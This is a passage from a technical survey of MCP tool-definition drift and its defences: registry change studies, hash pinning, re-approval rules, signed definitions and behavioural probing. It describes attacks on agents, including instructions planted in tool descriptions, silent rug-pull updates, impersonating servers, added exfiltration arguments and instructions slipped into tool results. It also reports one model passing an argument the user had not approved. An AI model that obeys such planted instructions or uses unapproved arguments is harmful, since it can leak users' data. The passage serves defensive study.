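Bharti recommends storing the hash of each description with its review and repeating the review whenever the hash changes. In the last 30 days of the study, this would have meant about 39 new reviews a day. As a backup, a scanner can check the whole registry on a fixed schedule. For 19,000 entries, a weekly sweep requires about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly sweep about 630. The registry has grown since then, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues counted 49,562 records in October 2026. A weekly sweep would now take about 7,100 checks a day.

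The full sweep is useful even if the hashes reveal every change, because a scanner can work from outdated input. Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner, found that 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts (4.0%) referred to descriptions that were no longer in the registry. In 379 of these cases, the description had already been replaced when the scanner checked it. A regular sweep limits how long such errors can last, provided the scanner first confirms that its copy of the registry is current.

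### Changes between published versions

Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server*, the September 2026 census of MCP servers, measured drift by comparing each server's published versions. In August, the official registry held 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, the earliest from September 2025. The comparison covered only the 8,900 servers with more than one version. For each new version, the census checked whether the description, packages or remote server addresses had changed.

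At least one of these had changed for 4,547 of the 8,900 servers (51.1%). The census classed a change as "silent" when the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change.

Most of these "silent" changes are probably less suspicious than the word suggests. 36.4% of the servers had changed their description, but any rewording counts, including a corrected spelling mistake. "Silent" means only that installed clients receive no alert. Anyone can find the changes by comparing two versions in the registry.

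In a more serious kind of change, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name but moved their remote server to a different host name, the part of a web address that identifies the machine or service. Kraishan expects that most were routine moves to a new provider, and the census's scanner found no overt tool poisoning in the source code it examined. But a takeover would look the same in the registry, which records the new address but not the reason for the move.

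The census describes such a move as sending an installed client's traffic to a new destination, but this happens only if the client looks up the address again. A client that saved the old address at installation will keep using it, which can create a different risk if the developer gives up the old domain and someone else registers it.

Among servers that changed at all, half first changed on the day they were published. This figure measures time from publication, not installation, and leaves out servers that never changed, so it doesn't support Kraishan's conclusion that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that has already changed the same day. A likelier explanation for the early changes is that many developers correct their entries soon after publishing them, which would also fit the high rate of change that Bharti found among new entries.

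### Reconciling the two studies

Three-quarters of servers never changed in Bharti's study, whereas half changed in the census. Most of the difference comes from the different denominators used.

| | Bharti | *Same Name, Different Server* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 88.6 days | Up to 11 months |
| Fields compared | Any part of the entry | Description, packages and remote addresses |
| Servers counted | 18,748 observed repeatedly | 8,900 with more than one version |
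| Servers that changed | 4,652 (24.8%) | 4,547 (51.1%) |

The census left out 12,743 servers that had only one version, and so no later version to compare. If they are included, 4,547 of 21,643 servers changed, or 21.0%, which is close to Bharti's 24.8%.

The close match is partly luck. The census covered a longer period, which should have revealed more changes, but it compared fewer fields. Bharti's measure counts a new version number as a change, while the census counted only differences in the description, packages or addresses. Many servers had joined the registry only recently, so they had little time to change in either study.

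The chance that a randomly chosen server's registry entry has ever changed is roughly between a fifth and a quarter, rising to about half if the developer publishes updates. Users are probably more likely to install maintained servers, so the lower estimate may understate how much change they face.

### Servers that move or disappear

Remote servers seem to change address rarely over a single month. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked the registry history of their 1,000 remote servers and found that 984 still listed the same address after a month. Six listed a different one, though one of these new addresses only added a query parameter. One server no longer listed a suitable remote address, and nine had left the registry by the time of the check.

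A server can still fail when its address stays the same, however. In the same month, the number of servers that the researchers couldn't reach rose from 40 to 119, and one provider accounted for 47 of the November failures. Liu and colleagues checked 1,869 remote servers from the Smithery registry every week and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. They attribute the decline mainly to compatibility problems as servers evolve, although they did not establish the cause of each failure.

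Servers found by scanning the internet appear and disappear even faster. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 464 such servers in a July 2026 scan, and 193 of them (41.6%) were missing from a second scan three days later. Some may have been short-lived experiments, and others may have been offline only during the second scan.

The registry itself shows little of this. By the end of Bharti's study, only 133 entries had gone missing, fewer than 1% of the total. Bharti also recorded 778 cases in which an entry vanished and later returned. Only 43 returned changed, 12 of them with a different description, so most of the gaps were probably brief technical faults. The data don't identify owners, so they can't show whether any server changed owners while its entry was missing.

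A missing server is therefore a poor sign of an attack. Comparing its definitions with the approved ones when it comes back is more useful for monitoring.

### What registry entries leave out

The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so none of the 72,606 version records in the census contains one. Bharti's blurbs aren't the text a model reads, either. An operator could add a malicious instruction to a tool description, or change what the tool does, without changing the registry entry, and the server would still count among the 75.2% that never changed.

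The registry figures therefore measure how quickly a review of registry entries goes out of date. They don't measure this for reviews of tool descriptions, which could go out of date faster or more slowly. A developer might rewrite tool descriptions every week without changing the registry blurb, or change the blurb without touching any tool.

In Bharti's study, the blurbs for 861 servers included a tool count. These counts rose 248 times and fell 17 times, and one went from 8 to 27 in a day. Developers wrote the counts themselves, so they may be wrong, but they suggest that a server may later offer many more tools than it did when the user approved it. Each new tool that can read private data or send data out adds ways that data could leak.

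### How the tools themselves change

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on changes to the tools, because they ran old and new versions of servers and compared the tool definitions. They matched server names from several catalogues to packages on npm. This gave 1,461 projects, of which 515 could be installed and run. Together, these had 9,273 published versions.

By the latest version, 32.5% of the tools from the first version had changed, 22.1% were gone, and 45.4% were the same. A host that saved every definition at installation and compared it with the latest version would therefore find a difference in more than half of the original tools.

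This is much higher than the registry figures, but the two aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues compared the first and last versions of each server, however far apart they were, so their result can't be converted into a monthly rate. They also left out servers that no longer worked, and the ones they studied were unusually active, with an average of 18 versions each. Projects that a developer published once and then abandoned would probably have changed less.

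The most common changes included edits to tool and argument descriptions, new tools, and new optional arguments. The average number of tools, number of arguments and length of descriptions all grew from version to version. Changes to existing tools often affect the input schema too, as 1,197 of the 2,004 in *SchemaCaps* (2026) did.

An attacker would need to make these same common changes. The calculator attack used an instruction in a tool description and an argument that could carry stolen data. An update to a legitimate tool may well lengthen its description and add an argument, so such a change is very weak evidence of the developer's intentions. The reviewer has to read the new text and ask what the new argument is for.

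Even changes made without malicious intent can make agents perform worse. Liu and colleagues had a language model update 123 servers in ways that imitated real developers, then gave agents the same tasks with the old and new versions. Task completion scores fell by 13.7% with GPT-5.4 and 14.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one test, a tool for finding train tickets gained two optional arguments for the lowest and highest price. GPT-5.4 set both to zero, found no trains and failed a task it had completed with the old version.

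## Pinning tool definitions and deciding when to ask for approval again

*Pinning* means recording exactly what a user approved, usually as a hash, and flagging or refusing anything that differs. It is easy to build and detects almost any change to a tool definition, but deciding how to respond to a change is harder. Developers of legitimate servers often edit their tool definitions, and a user who has to approve every edit may stop reading them. A host therefore needs a rule for *re-approval*, that is, for when to ask the user or administrator to consent again after a change.

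### How a pin works

A host can pin a tool, such as the weather tool from the earlier example, in five steps.

1. **Standardize.** Two copies of the same JSON can differ in spacing or in the order of their fields, and either difference would change the hash. The host removes these differences first. *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, a format for signed tool definitions, does this with a published standard that sorts the fields and deletes the space between them.
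2. **Hash.** The host computes a hash of the result, typically with the standard function SHA-256.
3. **Store.** When the user approves the tool, the host saves the hash with the approval. It should also save the definition itself, because a hash can't show what changed.
4. **Compare.** Each time the client fetches the tool list, the host hashes the new definition in the same way and compares the two hashes.
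5. **Respond.** If the hashes match, the approval stands. If they differ, the host can block the tool, ask the user again, or accept the new version and log the change.

Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, a program that runs between a host and its servers, pins a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval for updates.

### Which fields to hash

Approval screens usually show a tool's name and description, but a hash of only those two fields misses changes to the rest of the definition. *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project by the programmer jkelly-dev1, tested how much such a hash misses, using eight harmful changes to tool definitions and three harmless ones, such as a different order of fields.

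| Included in the hash | Harmful changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Name and description | 2 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Every field the protocol defines | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Everything the server sent | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 |

One programmer chose the eight changes, so the results don't estimate how many real attacks a pin would catch. But a pin that hashed only the name and description missed a new argument, a changed annotation, and an instruction to copy an argument into a web request's headers, where other computers on the route may be able to read it. The model never receives that instruction, so even a very cautious model couldn't reject it.

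Some programs also collapse spaces and strip invisible characters before hashing. In the test, this removed the remaining false alarm but also hid a harmful change, so the pin on the name and description caught only one of the eight harmful changes.

No version of the hash detected the eighth change, because that tool's input schema referred to a document on another site, which someone could edit without changing the definition. A host can refuse definitions with such references, or download the document and pin it too.

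The project also tested whether models react to the changes that a narrow pin misses, using 60 calls each to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of the changes had no measurable effect. The exception was an update that added an argument for an outside web address and let the tool accept undeclared arguments. Claude refused to proceed in all six trials. GPT called the tool in all six and included an argument that wasn't in the approved schema, though it never filled in the new address. Six trials per model on one task is a very small sample, but a hash comparison would have flagged the update whichever model the host used.

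Existing checks have often hashed too little of each tool's definition. Versions of mcp-scan up to 0.4.5 pinned only the description, and *SchemaCaps* found that version 0.4.2 gave no warning when a tool's schema changed and its description didn't. Version 0.4.6 removed pinning altogether. Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, has an optional check that covers more. According to its source code, which Socket reproduces, the check hashes each tool's description, input schema and title, so it would still miss a changed annotation. The application has to store the original hashes and decide how to respond to a change.

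### What a matching hash does not prove

Pinning detects only changes made after the user first approves a tool. If the calculator's description already contained the instruction to read private files at that point, the host would store the hash of the poisoned text and accept that text from then on.

A host also has to identify which server it is comparing. jkelly-dev1 set up a second server that reported the same name as an approved one and offered an identical tool. The host treated the second server as already approved when it stored pins under the name each server reported, but as new when it stored them under the command that started the server. For a remote server, the host can use the web address instead of the command.

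The cache lifetime delays the detection of changes, because a host can only compare definitions it has fetched. In a simulation with a decision point every 30 seconds, a server set a lifetime of five minutes and changed its tool after gaining approval. A host that respected the full lifetime let nine calls proceed before it detected the change. Capping the lifetime at one minute reduced this to one call. Fetching the list before every call reduced it to none but required an extra request each time. A host can reasonably fetch more often for tools that spend money or delete files.

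Finally, a server can change its code and leave the definition alone, which no comparison of definitions can detect.

### What clients did in September 2026

*Widening* is a change to an input schema that lets the agent pass values it could not pass before. On 30 September 2026, *SchemaCaps* tested whether eight products ask for approval again after such a change. The test server had a file-reading tool whose input schema widened during a session. The update removed a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an argument for a web address, but left the tool's name and description unchanged.

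| Product | Type | What happens when a schema widens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Library | Uses the new schema silently | Test and source code |
| MCP Python SDK | Library | Uses the new schema silently | Test and source code |
| Vercel AI SDK | Library | Silent, unless the developer turns on the check | Test and source code |
| VS Code | Host | Keeps the existing approval | Source code |
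| Claude Code | Host | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names | Documentation |
| Claude Desktop | Host | Could not be determined | Documentation |
| Cursor | Host | Could not be determined | Documentation |
| mcp-scan | Scanner | No warning | Test and source code |

None of the eight products was observed or documented to ask for approval again. This is limited evidence about hosts, because three of the products are libraries, which leave approval to whoever builds an application with them, and one is a scanner. The researchers ran none of the four hosts. They read the source code of one and relied on documentation for the other three. The finding about VS Code is the most informative, because its code ties approvals to an identifier derived from the tool's name. A tool therefore keeps its approval whatever arguments are added to it.

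### Administrator controls in ChatGPT and Claude

The survey left out ChatGPT, whose company workspaces have something close to pinning. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that after an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and inputs. Later changes take effect only when an administrator reviews and publishes them. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, new actions are off by default, and the administrator can compare the old and new versions of existing actions that have changed.

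A snapshot does more than a hash because the model continues to read the approved text while the new text awaits review. The agent can also keep working if the server still accepts the old calls; otherwise, calls can fail until an administrator refreshes the tools. The main weakness is that ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when a server needs review, so a useful correction could go unnoticed for months.

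The snapshot covers only the tool definition. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that ChatGPT also locks a public app's tool list when the developer submits it, but sends calls to the developer's live server. In developer mode, which is meant for testing, refreshing an app brings in new tools, descriptions and server instructions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*.

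Administrators can also weaken these protections. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three policies for actions that an app adds later: enable all of them, enable only those that read data, or disable them. If an administrator enables all of them, a new tool can become available before anyone has read its description.

Claude's controls mostly concern permission to run a tool. According to Anthropic, owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". If the setting for a member's role differs from the organization's, the stricter one applies. According to Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, new roles start with "Needs approval" for every connector. None of these guides describes asking for approval again when a tool's definition changes, so an owner who chooses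 "Always allow" seems to be trusting future versions too.

In Claude Cowork, a product for longer tasks, members must by default approve, for each task, any tool that can change data, even if every other setting is "Always allow". Read-only tools are exempt if the connector labels them read-only, which most custom connectors don't. This safeguard is useful, but the exemption relies on a label that the server writes and can later change.

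Anthropic leaves users to monitor custom connectors for changes. Its *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* warns that developers may change a tool's behaviour unexpectedly, and its newer documentation gives similar advice. Few users could follow this advice, because they have no copy of the old definition to compare with the new one. They also may not control when a new definition arrives. Wheelhouse, a company with a Claude connector, tells customers how to refresh their tool list but adds that it can usually refresh the list remotely.

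### Compatibility and authority

*SchemaCaps* shows why backward compatibility is the wrong test for an agent's permissions. An update is *backward compatible* if everything that worked before still works, and software developers use this test to decide whether an update is safe to install automatically.

Desktop Commander is a server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an argument called `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command and can be any text. The update was compatible with every old call. But a company might have written its rule about which commands are allowed for one shell, and that rule no longer determines what may run once the agent can choose the shell.

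Compatibility depends on whether old calls still work, while authority depends on which new calls become possible. If S is the old input schema, S′ the new one, and [S] the set of calls that S accepts, the two conditions are:

```
Compatible:       [S]  ⊆ [S′]
Non-amplifying:   π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". K is the set of arguments that carry authority, meaning their values can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how an action runs. `π_K[S]` is the set of value combinations that these arguments can take in calls that S accepts. An update is therefore non-amplifying if the old schema already allowed every combination of these values that the new one allows.

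For `shell`, the old set contained only "not supplied", and the new set adds every possible text. The update is compatible because the new set includes everything in the old one, but the agent's authority has grown because the new set also includes values that the old one didn't.

| Change | Do all old calls still work? | Does authority grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an optional `shell` argument | Yes | Yes |
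| Add a required `shell` argument | No | Yes |
| Allow fewer values for an argument | No | No |
| Reword the description | Yes | No |

The last row is "no" because the definition covers only the input schema. A reworded description can still steer the agent into using authority it already has.

If the agent omits an argument, *SchemaCaps* uses the default declared in the schema, or treats the value as "the server decides" if there is none. An update that changes a default can therefore increase authority even if the tool accepts exactly the same calls as before.

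An update can also allow new combinations of arguments. Suppose a tool requires either an `id` or a `full_path`, and an update makes both optional. The agent could already omit either one, so checking each argument separately would find nothing new. But the agent can now omit both, which leaves the server to choose what to act on. When a schema links arguments like this, *SchemaCaps* has the host ask the user instead of trying to work out whether the update allows new calls.

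Someone also has to decide which arguments belong in K. A page limit clearly doesn't carry authority and a destination address clearly does, but many cases are less obvious. Two of the researchers labelled 176 arguments separately and agreed on 84%. A program that classified arguments by name did worse, since a quarter of the arguments it flagged carried no authority and it missed at least 40% of those that did. *SchemaCaps* therefore treats every argument as carrying authority unless the client has marked it as harmless. The server can't influence this marking, so a malicious developer can't avoid an approval request by giving an argument a harmless-sounding name.

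### How often updates widened a tool

The researchers tested their rule on the official reference servers and 15 of the most downloaded third-party servers on npm. They sampled up to 20 releases of each server from January 2025 to September 2026, and obtained tool lists from 604 releases of 39 servers. Comparing each sampled release with the next, they found 1,197 cases where an existing tool's input schema had changed.

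Of those changes, 580 were compatible, and 412 of these (71%) widened the schema. A host that asked for approval only for incompatible changes would have accepted all 412 silently.

Most of the 412 are probably not dangerous, because by default the rule treats a larger page limit the same as a new destination for data. By the researchers' own labels, at least 76 of them, or 13% of the compatible changes, added or widened an argument that carries authority. Besides `shell`, these arguments included `webhookUrl` in the web-scraping server Firecrawl and `target_project_id` in a server for GitLab, where programmers store code.

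In addition, 129 of the compatible changes made a tool accept arguments that its schema didn't declare. Such changes can matter even though many programs ignore input they don't recognize, because a model may use the undeclared arguments, as GPT-5.6 Terra did in jkelly-dev1's test.

The name-based program flagged 84 of the 580 compatible changes as seeming to involve authority, and the researchers' own labels confirmed 66 of those. Two servers accounted for 62 of the 84, and one of them, which automates mobile phones, added the same two file-path arguments to 37 tools. None of the 84 came from the official servers. The results therefore show that popular servers do gain authority through compatible updates, but not how often a typical server does. The study covered only local servers, whose users can at least choose when to install a new version.

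### How many questions each rule would raise

The same releases can be used to compare four rules for re-approval. A full pin requires re-approval after any change to the definition, and a schema pin requires it after any change to the input schema. A compatibility rule requires it when old calls might stop working, and *SchemaCaps* requires it when authority might grow.

| Rule | Questions about existing tools | Changes it accepts without asking |
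|---|---|---|
| Full pin | 2,004 | Only those outside the definition |
| Schema pin | 1,197 | New descriptions |
| Compatibility | 617 | New descriptions and compatible widenings |
| *SchemaCaps* | 645 | New descriptions and schemas that only became narrower |

Under every rule, the host would also ask about 907 tools that were entirely new.

The compatibility rule and *SchemaCaps* requested approval almost equally often, but for different changes. *SchemaCaps* accepted 323 changes that could break old calls but added no authority. A failed call is a nuisance, but the user has no new permission to consider. *SchemaCaps* requested approval for all 412 compatible widenings, which the compatibility rule accepted.

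Much of the apparent reduction in questions with *SchemaCaps*, compared with full pinning, comes from leaving attacks through tool descriptions to some other defence. Of the 2,004 questions raised by full pinning, 807 concerned only a description or title, which *SchemaCaps* doesn't examine. Tool poisoning usually relies on the description, so a host can't simply ignore those changes. A host that used *SchemaCaps* for schemas and also asked about every new description would raise at least about 1,450 questions, at most 28% fewer than with full pinning.

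*SchemaCaps* also has smaller gaps. It requires new approval if a tool loses its read-only label, but its published rule has no such check for a tool that gains one, which could matter in a host that skips approval for read-only tools. A malicious developer could also change a tool's code and slightly narrow its schema in the same release. *SchemaCaps* would accept that release, while the full pin would at least give someone a reason to look at it.

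The rule is also harder to implement than a hash comparison. In a test with 330 artificial changes that increased authority, an earlier version of *SchemaCaps* accepted 27 without requesting approval. After the two causes were fixed, it accepted none of the 330 and none of 333 in a second test. A typical decision took 22 milliseconds, but the slowest took 10.5 seconds. A simpler rule, which accepts an update only if the old schema would have allowed every new call, requested approval 693 times and missed seven changes that *SchemaCaps* classified as increasing authority. The simpler rule would still be a reasonable choice for many hosts because its code is much simpler.

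### Approval fatigue

A question protects users only if they read it. In the interviews described earlier, nearly half of the participants had stopped reading warnings closely, but they were talking about permission requests in general. *SchemaCaps* argues that even 645 questions in 21 months "still invite rubber-stamping", though it did not test its rule on users.

The averages suggest this would depend heavily on the server. If a host asked about each tool separately, a full pin would raise about eight questions per update for the third-party servers (1,895 questions in 228 updates) and about one every three updates for the official ones (109 in 337). *SchemaCaps* would reduce the third-party average to 2.7 questions per update.

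But a host can show all the changes in an update on one approval screen. When the phone-automation server added the same two arguments to 37 tools, one screen could have covered them all. This grouping would limit even a full pin to 565 screens, one for each update in the study, fewer than the 645 separate questions under *SchemaCaps*. Some of those screens would be long, and users may skim long lists too. Still, part of the fatigue comes from how hosts present changes rather than how many they detect.

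It also helps if a host hashes the whole definition and logs every difference, but asks for approval again only when a schema widens or a description gains new instructions. Recognizing new instructions takes a scanner or a trained reviewer, and the scanners tested so far are not reliable enough to do it alone. In a company, an administrator can decide once for everyone whether to approve a change, as in ChatGPT's workspaces.

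Asking for approval again is less urgent if the host keeps using the old definition, but developers who want their updates to reach users may look for ways around this. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) describes one already in use. When MCProspero's server detects that a client has an outdated definition, it adds instructions to a tool result telling the model what to do. This is meant to keep tools working, but it sends new instructions through a channel that pinning doesn't cover. A malicious server could do the same, so a host that pins definitions still has to treat tool results as untrusted.

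### Signed definitions

A hash shows that a definition changed, but not who changed it. A digital signature can help with that. The developer signs the definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the text since.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes signing MCP tool definitions. Each signed definition would include the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions.

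1. It checks the signature and rejects the definition if the check fails.
2. If the tool is new, it asks the user for approval.
3. If the version number has increased, it asks again.
4. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it reports possible tampering and asks again.
5. If the version is older than the approved one, it follows a policy to allow it, warn the user or block it.

This works well against impersonation. An attacker can copy a trusted company's tool name and description, but can't sign them with that company's key. A signature would also help when a server moves to a new address, because the same key would suggest that the same developer still controls it. (Bhatt and colleagues call impersonation "tool poisoning", which is not the usual meaning of the term.)

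A signature doesn't make the signed text safe. The calculator's developer could have signed its poisoned description, and every check would have passed. A poisoned description would also pass if an honest developer sold the project along with the key, or if someone stole the key.

ETDI's protection against rug pulls is also weaker than Bhatt and colleagues suggest. In their example, users approve a wallpaper tool that later starts uploading their documents. The developer changes only the code and keeps the version number at 1.0. The signature on the unchanged definition would still be valid, so the client would have no reason to ask for approval again. Bhatt and colleagues propose including a hash of the specification for the service behind the tool, but the developer could leave that specification unchanged too.

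Their optional policy engine would be more useful here. It is a separate program that checks each action against rules about the tool, the data and the circumstances, so it could block a wallpaper tool from accessing documents. It works only if the tool can't reach those files another way, and a local server could open them directly unless a sandbox prevented it.

ETDI would also ask users to approve every new version, even one that only corrects a description, so it wouldn't reduce the number of approval requests. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that re-approval needs careful design and that developers would have to protect their keys. Their paper provides working code but no tests with users.

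### Proposals to change the protocol

MCP developers have proposed building some of these checks into the protocol. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for software that manages MCP servers, describes SEP-1766, a proposal to require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash of every tool. A companion proposal, SEP-1763, would standardize programs that inspect or modify MCP messages in transit. Both proposals were still open on 1 May 2026, and neither was part of the specification.

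Published hashes of tool definitions would make it easier for a client to request a particular version or for two companies to confirm that they reviewed the same one. They would add little protection against a malicious server, which could change a definition and send either a new hash or the old one with it. The client would still have to compute the hash itself and compare it with its own record, which it can already do without published hashes.

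In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project listed five other open proposals for annotations or related features, two of them drafts and three at the earlier proposal stage. They included labels for secrets, unsafe output and trusted tools. GitHub and OpenAI staff jointly wrote the draft on trust and sensitivity. These labels could help a host decide when to ask for approval, but they don't show whether a tool has changed. If the server supplies a label, that label also needs to be pinned.

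Work on signatures has advanced furthest outside the project. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed messages and signed tool definitions that would work with the existing protocol. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards. Submission doesn't mean that the organization endorses the proposal. Sharif submitted the first version in March 2026 and a revision on 21 August. The revision expires on 22 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

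## Checking behaviour that a tool definition does not show

A server can change what a tool does without changing the tool's definition. A currency converter could start using a false exchange rate, or send each amount to a third party, and the hash of its definition would stay the same. Test calls can reveal false answers, but they miss a server that gives the right answer and also copies the data elsewhere. To detect the copying, users need to see the server's files and network connections, which they can normally do only for local servers.

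### Comparing a tool with its earlier answers

*ProbeID*, published in October 2026, describes a checker that compares a tool's current answers with those it gave when the user approved it.

1. **Record.** At approval, the checker generates test inputs that fit the tool's input schema, including extreme values and calls with and without optional arguments. It sends them to the tool and stores the answers.
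2. **Clean.** It removes fields that normally differ from call to call, such as timestamps and request numbers. It also sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals.
3. **Replay.** Later, it sends the tool a random selection of the stored inputs and keeps the selection secret.
4. **Measure.** It gives each pair of old and new answers a distance between 0 (identical) and 1 (completely different), then takes the average.
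5. **Decide.** If the average is below a threshold, it accepts the tool. Otherwise it abstains, and the host can block the tool or ask a person. If several tools claim to be the approved one, the checker picks the closest match, unless two are too close to call.

The distance can be exact or structural. If one value changes in an answer with five fields, the exact distance is 1 and the structural distance is 0.2. Exact distance needs fewer test calls when a tool's answers are consistent, but structural distance works better when they naturally vary.

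The selection has to be secret because a malicious server that knew the test inputs could pass every time by answering those honestly and falsifying the rest. Suppose a server is programmed in advance to answer honestly on 90% of possible inputs. The probability that it answers *m* random tests honestly is 0.9ᵐ, so 29 tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one false answer. A server could also learn the stored inputs from repeated checks, and the researchers don't claim any protection against that.

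### How many test calls are enough

When several tools have the same definition, the checker has to find the genuine one. The study proves that it will do so with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of test calls satisfies:

```
m > (2/γ²) × ln(2(n + k)/δ)
```

- *m* is the number of test inputs, which the checker sends to every candidate.
- *γ* (gamma) is the margin, the amount by which a wrong tool's expected distance exceeds the genuine tool's.
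- *n* is the number of tools in the registry and *k* is the number of impostors added to it, so there are at most *n* + *k* candidates.
- *δ* (delta) is the acceptable probability of a wrong choice.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the genuine tool always gives the same answers and the checker uses the exact distance, γ is the share of test inputs that the impostor answers differently. With nine candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(360), or about 5.886. An impostor that answers half the inputs differently has γ = 0.5, so 2/γ² is 8 and the checker needs 48 test calls. If γ is 0.2, 2/γ² is 50 and the checker needs 295 calls.

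The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of *m* independent measurements between 0 and 1 has a chance of at most 2e^(−2mε²) of differing from its true value by ε or more. The chance that this happens to at least one candidate is at most *n* + *k* times as large. The genuine tool comes out closest as long as every average is within γ/2 of its true value, so setting ε to γ/2 and the total chance to δ gives the formula.

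After approval, a host usually has only one tool to check for replacement. The study's condition for refusing a replacement is the same formula with a single candidate.

| Margin γ | Test calls, nine candidates | Test calls, one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 295 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 4,709 | 2,952 |

The margin matters much more than the number of candidates. Doubling the candidates from nine to 18 raises the first figure only from 48 to 53, but halving the margin quadruples it. Nobody knows the margin of an attack that hasn't happened yet, so a user can calculate how small a change a given number of tests would reliably detect, but can't use the formula to certify that a tool is unchanged.

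The proof also assumes that the checker draws its test inputs at random and that each measurement is independent of the others. A tool that counts its own calls breaks the independence assumption, because the same input gives a different answer each time. In an experiment with such a tool, the checker abstained in all 30 trials when it reused one session, and identified the genuine tool in all 30 when it started a fresh copy for each set of tests.

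The stored answers must also come from a trustworthy tool, because the checker, like a pin, can't detect a problem that already existed at approval.

### Eleven weeks of real tools

The researchers also tracked 59 read-only tools on 16 public servers, each at a fixed version. They replayed the same test inputs eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

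| Tools | What changed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecasts and air quality | The weather changed |
| One tool that recommends AWS documentation | Its recommendations, with a distance of 0.10 after a day and 1.00 after 55 days | Probably the documentation service behind it |
| Three tools on reinstalled servers | The wording of error messages | Probably a different version of a library that the servers depend on |

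None of these changes is evidence of an attack. The servers were a small selection with good reputations or many downloads, so 7 in 59 isn't an estimate for servers in general. But the result shows that pinning a server's version doesn't stop its answers from changing. In the AWS case, two other tools on the same server didn't change.

The researchers left out three other tools whose apparent changes were caused by the measurement. One started listing an extra folder because someone had renamed a folder on the researchers' machine.

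They later applied the exact distance to the final set of answers, with up to 32 test inputs per tool. The checker refused four of the 59 tools. Three of these were among the seven that had changed, and the fourth was refused because of a measurement fault. Of the four changed tools that the checker accepted, three had only one stored test input. With one input, the allowance for chance is larger than the maximum possible distance, so the checker accepts any answer. The fourth tool's answers varied so much between ordinary calls that its threshold was also useless.

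A consistent answer can also be uninformative. Ten of the 35 tools that answered consistently at the start had returned an error to every test input.

### Wrong values in an agent's work

The researchers tested whether such checks protect an agent by giving it 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced these servers with versions that had the same names and definitions but sometimes returned wrong values. Afterwards, they sent each of the agent's calls to the genuine server and compared the answers. They counted a task as tainted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

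| | No checker | Structural distance, up to 512 inputs | Exact distance, up to 32 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values received | 93 | 20 | 22 |
| Tainted tasks | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 | 84 |
| Test calls made | 0 | 126,428 | 8,412 |

Neither version of the checker refused a call when the servers were genuine. The exact distance did about as well as the structural distance and used a fifteenth as many test calls, so it is the better choice for tools like these, whose outputs don't vary.

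The exact version missed wrong values from only two tools. One calculated a property of a stored matrix, but the test inputs named matrices that nobody had created, so both the genuine and the false server replied that the matrix didn't exist. The other converted batches of units, and the checker could generate only seven different inputs for it, none of which triggered a false conversion. More test calls of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the measured distance for both tools was zero.

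Under the benchmark's own scoring, the task success rate was 100% with and without the false servers. Someone who relied on that score would have missed that the agent received wrong results from tools including medical calculators.

Behavioural checks can also refuse harmless updates. In another experiment, the researchers fixed their rules in advance and simulated updates to 38 tools. When every answer was false, the checker, using the structural distance and every stored input, refused all 22 local tools that had enough varied test inputs. When only about one answer in 20 was false, it accepted 14 of the 22. A stricter threshold caught those 14 as well, but it also refused every harmless update that altered an answer, for instance by adding a field. Even the original threshold refused all 16 tools whose error messages had only been reworded. A behavioural check therefore creates the same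 work as a pin, because someone has to decide whether each change is acceptable and, if it is, record the new answers.

### What test calls cannot reveal

An email tool could deliver each message, send a copy to an attacker, and return the usual confirmation, much as a malicious update to the Postmark package did. The checker would measure a distance of zero because the copy does not appear in the tool's answer.

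A server can also behave harmfully only for a particular customer or on a particular date. *ProbeID* includes a test of a tool that should release a protected file only to callers with a valid access token. A replacement version released it to anyone. Half the test inputs used an invalid token, so the distance between the two versions was 0.50 and the checker detected the change. A replacement that made an exception only for the attacker's own secret token would have passed, because no test input would contain that token.

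Other tools are unsafe to call as a test. A payment tool might spend real money, and a deletion tool might destroy real files. The researchers recommend testing such tools on a resettable copy or in a mode that doesn't carry out the action, and not testing them if neither is available. Users can rarely reset a remote server, so many of the most dangerous tools will go untested.

### Monitoring live answers

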